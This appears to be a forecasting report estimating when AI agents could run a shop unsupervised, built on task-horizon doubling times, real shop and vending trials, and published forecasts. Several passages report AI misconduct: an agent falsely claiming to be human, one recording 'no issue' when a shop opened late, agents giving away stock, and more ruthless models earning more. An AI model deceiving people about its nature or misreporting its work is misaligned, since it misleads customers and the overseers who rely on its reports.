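The only reported profit comes from Project Vend, in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The trial began in mid-2025 and lost money in its first weeks, according to IntuitionLabs. Employees talked the agent into steep discounts, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic suggested that the model was too eager to help and made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice."

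Anthropic and Andon Labs then added one agent to design merchandise and another to act as chief executive. The Observer reports that the business eventually became profitable and expanded to Anthropic's offices in New York and London. The AI chief executive doesn't count as supervision, and neither does a redesign finished beforehand. But the Observer gives no profit figures, so it isn't clear whether the profit covers the model fees and the wages of the people who restocked the machines.

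A similar machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom failed. Journalists persuaded the agent to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

The table puts the trials in the same terms.

| Business | When | Highest standard met | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Market | Since April 2026 | Solvency for about five months, from its starting balance | Several interventions over labour rules, plus a prompted and reviewed dismissal |
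| Stockholm café | Since April 2026 | Solvency for about a month, doubtful by November | A change of model and probably extra money |
| Project Vend, first version | Several weeks in 2025 | No profit | Redesign after the losses |
| Project Vend, later version | Before April 2026 | Profit, for an unknown period and with unknown costs | Unknown after the redesign |
| Newsroom vending machine | Before April 2026 | No profit | Unknown |

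None of these trials has demonstrably completed an unsupervised month with a clean profit.

### How much can two failures show?

The newsroom trial took place before the earliest date for the lenient combination, so only the shop and the café can test that date. If an agent should succeed in half of its attempts, two independent failures would happen one time in four. Even three would have a one-in-eight chance, which isn't negligible.

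They aren't fully independent either. The same company built both, so a weakness in its software could have made both fail. Counting each unprofitable month separately doesn't provide independent evidence, because the rent, unsold stock and lost customers carry over from one month to the next.

Suppose that in early August a person considered the lenient combination and the reference case equally likely. With a 130-day doubling time, an agent would have a 50% chance of a successful month under the lenient combination and about a 3% chance under the reference case. After two independent failures, that person should lower the probability of the lenient combination from 50% to 21%, or to 34% if the two failures count as one. Five independent failures would be needed to bring it below 5%.

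The shops may also need more than 30 hours of management a month. Luna handles hiring, schedules, buying, pricing, bookkeeping and customers' questions. If that adds up to 167 hours of connected work, an agent with a 30-hour horizon would have about a 19% chance of managing it, even with no domain penalty. The chance of two failures would then be about 65%, assuming the outcomes are independent. A vending business is closer to the 30-hour assumption, and Project Vend is the one business that made a profit.

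### Were the trials fair?

The shops started on older models, but they still had problems after Andon Labs switched to newer ones. Luna started on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't Anthropic's strongest model. It was running on Claude Fable 5 in July, according to News Anyway, when an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue". Mona started on Gemini. The café has since moved to a newer OpenAI model, Kenh14 reports, and still had an empty food display in November.

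The objection is therefore strongest for the spring. It still has some force later, because a better model takes over a shop with its predecessor's lease, stock and reputation. A fair test of a new model would start with a new shop.

Andon Labs also opened the shops to find out where agents fail, and its founders didn't expect the San Francisco shop to be lucrative. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) calls it "part store and part social experiment". The founders, rather than Luna, chose the shop's expensive lease. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report, Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, but the shop took in about $130.

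On the other hand, the experiment brought in customers that an ordinary new shop wouldn't have had. In *On Running a Real Business*, a first-person account of the shop, Luna acknowledged after 13 days that some people came out of curiosity about AI. Newspapers and television stations also gave the shop free publicity. It is hard to say whether the experiment made it harder or easier overall to make a profit.

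The most serious objection is that a human manager might have lost money too. A new boutique paying $7,500 a month in rent could easily lose money in its first five months, and nobody ran a comparable shop with a human in charge. METR tests agents on tasks that people can complete, so a shop that no manager could make profitable would be a poor test of a task horizon.

Suppose a competent human had a 30% chance of making a profit in a given month, and the agent had half that chance, 15%. Two independent attempts by the agent would both fail 72% of the time, so results like these would be almost no evidence against the lenient combination.

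In a simulated vending business, the best models averaged thousands of dollars in profit, compared with a human baseline of $844, according to IntuitionLabs. This doesn't show that agents are better shopkeepers than people, because the simulation lacks employees like Andon Market's, and the models that did well in it belong to the same generation of systems that gave away stock in a real office. Petersson also told reporters that more ruthless models had been more profitable in tests, according to etailment, so higher profits may come with worse conduct.

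How the shops lost money is more informative than the losses. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25, and nothing in the shop had a price tag, so customers had to ask it for prices over a phone. Mona removed nearly all the food from a café because some pastries had gone to waste. A human manager could also lose money at that rent, but probably wouldn't make those mistakes or leave them uncorrected for months.

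### Which projections become less likely?

These businesses don't rule out any date, but they make the lenient combination less likely for shops and cafés with employees, perishable stock or high rent. They provide much less evidence about vending machines or a small web shop, where an hour of management a day is more realistic.

The mistakes suggest that the assumption of no domain penalty is the weakest part of the combination. Mona's ordering and Luna's forgotten handbook both involved keeping track of a changing business over weeks, which METR's self-contained tasks mostly don't require. Two other assumptions give later dates that haven't been tested yet. If agents' horizons are 3.3 times shorter on business work, which adds 1.7 doublings, the date moves to mid-March 2027 at 130 days per doubling. Requiring 80% reliability instead, with no domain penalty, adds 2.4 doublings and moves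 the date to early June 2027.

The failures also don't rule out the reference case or any of the 27 dates in the grid, since the earliest of these is February 2027. They fit the reference case well, but they would fit a much later date almost as well. We would expect shops to fail whether a projection gives an agent a 3% chance of success this year or a 0.1% chance.

A success would be much more informative than a failure. In the comparison above, one success would favour the lenient combination over the reference case by about 15 to one, while one failure favours the reference case by slightly less than two to one. To demonstrate a success, someone would have to publish a full month's accounts, including model fees and wages, with a log of every human intervention. A cheap web shop would be a better candidate than another boutique on an expensive street.

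## How do the dates compare with stated expectations?

The best-known forecasts about AI and business involve one human in charge, so they don't describe a business that runs unsupervised. Forecasts about AI research come closer to full autonomy, but they cover a different kind of work. To compare either kind of forecast with the reference case's date of June 2029, we have to work out what task horizon the forecast implies.

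### Forecasts about businesses

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the boldest dated forecast. At the company's developer conference, he predicted with 70 to 80% confidence that the first billion-dollar company with a single human employee would appear in 2026, according to *The First Trillion-Dollar Company With No Employees* (Frey, 2026). He thought the most likely fields were proprietary trading (trading with the firm's own money), developer tools and automated customer service. CEO Interviews reports that he repeated the forecast in May 2026, and Eastern Eye's *Anthropic CEO says first one-person £740 million AI company could emerge* quotes him as saying, "We're actually on track to achieve it."

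The forecast's deadline is 31 December 2026, and people disagree about whether it has already come true. In April, Frey (2026) said in *The One-Person Empire* that it had, citing Medvi, a company that sells weight-loss drugs through online consultations. Matthew Gallagher started Medvi at home in September 2024 with $20,000 and a set of AI tools. In its first full year, it made a profit of 16.2%, or about $65 million, on revenue of $401 million. In June, however, Infostart's *Egyszemélyes unikornis vagy egyszemélyes átverés* (2026) found no genuine one-person, billion-dollar AI company.

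Medvi doesn't quite fit the forecast, since Gallagher runs it with his brother and $401 million is its revenue, not its value. The second objection is fairly weak if Frey's figures are right, because at 15 times annual profit the company would sell for nearly a billion dollars. A bigger problem is that selling prescription drugs requires doctors and pharmacists, who presumably work for other firms, so a payroll of two is weak evidence of how much of the work AI does.

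Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described a bet among technology executives on the year the first such company will appear. Neither Frey nor Infostart reports which year he picked.

A one-person company in 2026, as Amodei expects, is compatible with the reference case, in which the founder can't take a month off until 2029. The founder can check the agents' work as often as necessary. In the reference case, agents are 80% reliable on one-hour business tasks by mid-November 2026, so a founder who reviews each hour's worth of work could already delegate a lot.

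The forecast also comes true if just one founder builds a billion-dollar company. If 10,000 founders try and their results are independent, a one-in-7,200 chance for each gives about a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. By contrast, the reference case requires an agent to succeed four times out of five.

Eastern Eye also reports that Angela Jiang believes the technology for such a company already exists and the rest depends on whether the idea catches on in the market. If she is right, longer task horizons would do little to bring the date forward.

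The founders of Andon Labs expect AI to run businesses but haven't given a date. Axel Backlund told the Observer that he and his co-founder, Lukas Petersson, are "quite sure" AI will be capable of managing. Petersson said they want to automate every part of an organization, and that they will learn from whatever fails how far away that is. Backlund hopes to keep Luna running throughout the three-year lease on the San Francisco shop and to try new models as they come out. The lease should end around spring 2029, a few months before the reference case's date.

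### Forecasts about research and general ability

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts, including dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

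Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast dates much closer on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This forecast is the closest to the subject of this report, because managing a shop from a computer is white-collar work.

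Lifland and colleagues conclude from METR's estimates for Anthropic that AI alone makes progress there about 1.7 times as fast. The runs of their own model that match this figure give a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. A simpler extrapolation of AI's "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing promising research, gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.

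The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it seems, because much of the data comes from one company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also considered the employees' estimates very weak evidence. Staff gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls. According to Infobae, METR also cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly because the subject was urgent. They acknowledge that they may have made modelling errors, but doubt that any would overturn their main conclusions.

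Benjamin Todd reached similar dates from Anthropic's internal data. According to thezvi, he projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

The developers' statements are a little more cautious. Anthropic has said that if the trend continues, agents could in 2027 manage tasks that take a person weeks, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman expects AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030, and rival executives expect it sooner, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. *METR Time Horizons*, the post that predicts growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, still says the current rate suggests a median of three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.

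The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects much slower progress. The median expert gives even odds that AI will succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks by 2030.

| Who | When | What they forecast | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Businesses** | | | | |
| Amodei | Repeated in May 2026 | A billion-dollar company with one human employee | 2026 | 70–80% |
| Altman | By June 2026 | A billion-dollar company with one person | Not reported | None given |
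| Backlund | April 2026 | AI capable of managing | None given | "Quite sure" |
| **Research and general ability** | | | | |
| Anthropic | 2026 | Tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 | None given; assumes the trend continues |
| OpenAI | 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | An automated coder | Mid-2028 | 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | "Likely" |
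| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Todd | November 2026 | Nearly full automation of Anthropic's research | End of 2027 | "Plausibly" |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026 | AGI | Early 2029 | 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour tasks | By 2030 | 50% |
| Altman | June 2026 | AI surpasses human intelligence | By 2030 | None given |

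### What pace would make them true?

Turning the projection formula around gives the doubling time that each forecast needs:

doubling time needed = days until the forecast date / number of doublings

Most of these forecasters didn't specify a task horizon, so someone else has to choose one. Kokotajlo is an exception. In April he cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the next table, a work-year is twelve work-months, or 2,004 hours, and every row except the panel's starts from Mythos Preview.

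| Forecast | Horizon assumed | Doublings | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 | One work-year at 80%, as for an automated coder | 9.3 | 68 days |
| All white-collar work by the end of 2027 | The reference case | 9.1 | 70 days |
| OpenAI's automated researcher by March 2028 | One work-year at 80% | 9.3 | 78 days |
| Kokotajlo's automated coder by mid-2028 | One work-year at 80% | 9.3 | 87 days |
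| AGI by early 2029 | The reference case | 9.1 | 114 days |
| OpenAI's automated researcher by March 2028 | One work-month at 80% | 5.8 | 126 days |
| Altman's "by 2030", read as the end of 2030 | The reference case | 9.1 | 191 days |
| Anthropic's tasks of weeks by the end of 2027 | Two work-weeks at 50% | 2.3 | 273 days |
| The panel's eight-hour tasks by 2030 | Eight hours at 80%, up from 1.5 hours at the time of the survey | 2.4 | About 600 days |

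METR's fitted trends have doubling times of 89 to 196 days, so the first four rows require faster growth than any of them. The 2027 forecasts require doubling times of 68 and 70 days, which is close to the pace we would see if the growth of time horizons sped up as much as that of Anthropic's benchmark scores. The doubling time from Mythos Preview to GPT-6 Astra was about 113 days.

The reference case still arrives at the end of 2027 if the first doubling takes 130 days and each later one takes about a sixth less time than the one before, so the doubling time doesn't have to fall to 70 days immediately. The growth from Mythos Preview to Astra doesn't rule this out, because it covers less than two doublings. Reaching 40 hours would take 172 days at a constant 130 days per doubling and 167 days with shrinking doubling times, and it actually took 149.

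Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date also depends on doubling times getting shorter. He put the doubling time in April at four months, and if it stayed there, the 80% horizon would reach one work-year in May 2029.

Kokotajlo's automated coder is about as demanding as the reference-case shop. A tenfold domain penalty raises the 80% horizon the shop requires on software from 167 hours to 1,670, compared with 2,004 for the coder. If the horizon doubles every 130 days, the coder would arrive about five weeks after an agent that can run the shop. Someone who accepts both Kokotajlo's date and a tenfold penalty should therefore expect an agent to run a shop for a month by around mid-2028, a year earlier than in the reference case.

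How ambitious OpenAI's March 2028 target is depends on what counts as a researcher. If finishing month-long, well-specified projects 80% of the time is enough, the target is about a month earlier than the date projected by the trend with a 130-day doubling time. If a researcher has to manage year-long projects, the horizon must double every 78 days to meet the target. OpenAI's measurements of its own research tasks suggest a later date. They put the 50% horizon at about 2.2 hours in October 2026, doubling every 153 days, and at that pace it would reach a work-month around the end of May 2029. But a work-month of an experienced researcher's time is a harder requirement than a work-month on METR's scale.

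Anthropic's forecast that agents will handle tasks lasting weeks is the easiest to meet. Even if the doubling time slowed to nine months, agents would complete two-week software tasks with 50% reliability by the end of 2027. At 130 days per doubling, they would reach that point in early February 2027. Business work such as running a shop would take longer, because requiring 80% reliability and applying a tenfold penalty moves the date for two-week tasks to February 2029.

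The panel's forecast may already have come true, though it implies a doubling time three times as long as that of METR's slowest trend. If 80% horizons have doubled every 130 days since Mythos Preview, they passed eight hours in early October 2026. If Astra's 50% and 80% horizons are as far apart as Mythos Preview's, its 80% horizon was nearly eight hours when OpenAI released it in September.

The experts would look much less pessimistic if they had ordinary work in mind. On OpenAI's internal tasks, the estimated 80% horizon was only 16 minutes in October, or 4.9 doublings short of eight hours. At 153 days per doubling, agents would reach eight hours in November 2028. But the 80% estimate rose only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October, which implies a doubling time of roughly two years and a date in the mid-2030s. Those 80% estimates are shaky, but they show how someone could know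 about METR's chart and still expect slow progress on ordinary work.

### Disagreement about pace and about success

In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four and cut the horizon an automated coder needs to a third of its previous length. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement makes the date about six months earlier. That is about a third of the total shift of roughly a year and a half, so only the remainder reflects faster expected progress. The exact share depends on how much doublings shorten in his model.

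The required horizon may not be a fixed number. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote in August that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The horizon needed to run a shop is also uncertain, since nobody has shown that an agent with a 167-hour horizon on business work can keep one profitable for a month.

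On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She distinguishes three milestones by asking what would happen to a sector's output if the humans or the machines disappeared:

- **Adequacy:** machines can produce something without people, even if output collapses.
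- **Parity:** losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the people left.

Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She therefore expects AI to meet the easiest definition about three years before the hardest. At a constant 130 days per doubling, three years is 8.4 doublings, almost as many as the whole reference case requires. However, Cotra expects progress to accelerate sharply during that period.

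Andon Market would arguably pass a version of the adequacy test that lets people do the physical work. Luna ordered stock, and customers bought about $20,000 of it in five months. Making a clean profit in four months out of five is a much higher standard, but it is still below supremacy, because a good human manager might do better. Two people could watch the same shop and agree on how fast AI is improving, but still give dates years apart for "AI can run a business" because they use different standards.

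Naam and AI Futures also disagree partly over definitions. Naam says that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks inside AI companies by more than a hundredfold, and considers this a failed forecast. *AI 2027* used METR-style software tasks, and Naam acknowledges that it anticipated a gap between those tasks and real work. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, or more than two years at 130 days per doubling, so it matters a great deal to a shop owner even if nobody was wrong about benchmarks. But Naam also claims that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly, and no choice of definition would resolve that disagreement about pace.

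### How earlier forecasts turned out

Progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. With data up to July 2026, they revised that to about 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

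The scenario expects each doubling of the task horizon to take less time than the last, so an error in its curve can grow quickly. After METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the scenario had agents reaching an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. Agents reached four hours in April or May 2026, depending on whether Naam's figure or METR's is right for Mythos Preview, so the curve was three to five months early. According to Naam, the scenario also had agents completing tasks that take months by late 2026. The 130-day line gives an 80% horizon of about ten hours for late November. Two months of work is 334 hours, or five more doublings, which puts the curve about 21 months early by then.

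Other forecasts have been too slow. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below 40 hours. Less than two months later, she wrote that her forecasts felt much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. By September, Astra was at roughly 40 hours. The 130-day line reaches 67 hours at the end of December, which is nearly three times her median and about six months of progress ahead of it. METR's 2025 trend also fell behind.

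Ryan Greenblatt's expectations have been too high in one case and too low in another. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) looked back at arguments for very fast progress that he had found reasonably compelling. Those arguments might have implied a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, when GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours. Agents passed eight hours in February 2026. For 2026, he then expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, but METR's estimate for Anthropic was near two times.

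Researchers at AI Futures were similarly surprised. In August 2026, their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate by November, but they now think it is. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, even though events overall have moved more slowly than the scenario predicted. The 75% figure compares many predicted measurements with what happened, while the five-month figure covers only how much AI is speeding up AI research and is based on a heavily redacted study of one company.

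If Lifland and colleagues overestimate the speed of progress as much as *AI 2027* did, their end-of-2027 dates become May to August 2028. But correcting only in that direction would ignore the misses by Cotra, METR and the AI Futures model itself. Several of these errors were around half a year on forecasts made no more than a year ahead, so no 2029 date, including the reference case's, deserves much confidence.

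### Who benefits from an early date?

Anthropic had a large financial stake in expectations about AI agents in 2026. It raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and confidentially filed draft papers for a stock-market listing, according to *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026). Newsroom America reports that it has since gone public. While Anthropic was preparing for the listing, METR reviewed its data at the company's invitation. Investors will pay more for Anthropic if they expect its agents to replace whole departments soon. Amodei's forecast of a one-person company also advertises the tools such a founder would buy.

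Buntz reports that Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development just as it was seeking more capital. This doesn't prove that Anthropic is disinterested, because a warning that AI is becoming extremely powerful can also attract investors. OpenAI's published success rates are more convincing evidence of disinterest. They show its agents failing about two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour research tasks, and a company promoting an automated researcher by March 2028 has little reason to advertise results that cast doubt on that target.

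Forecasters outside the companies have interests too. Andon Labs gets attention whether its shops succeed or fail, which may be why its founders are relaxed about the losses. The AI Futures authors want developers to pause or slow down, and an early date makes that case more urgent. They are open about this, and they publish enough of their reasoning for others to check, whereas Altman's "by 2030" can't be checked in the same way.
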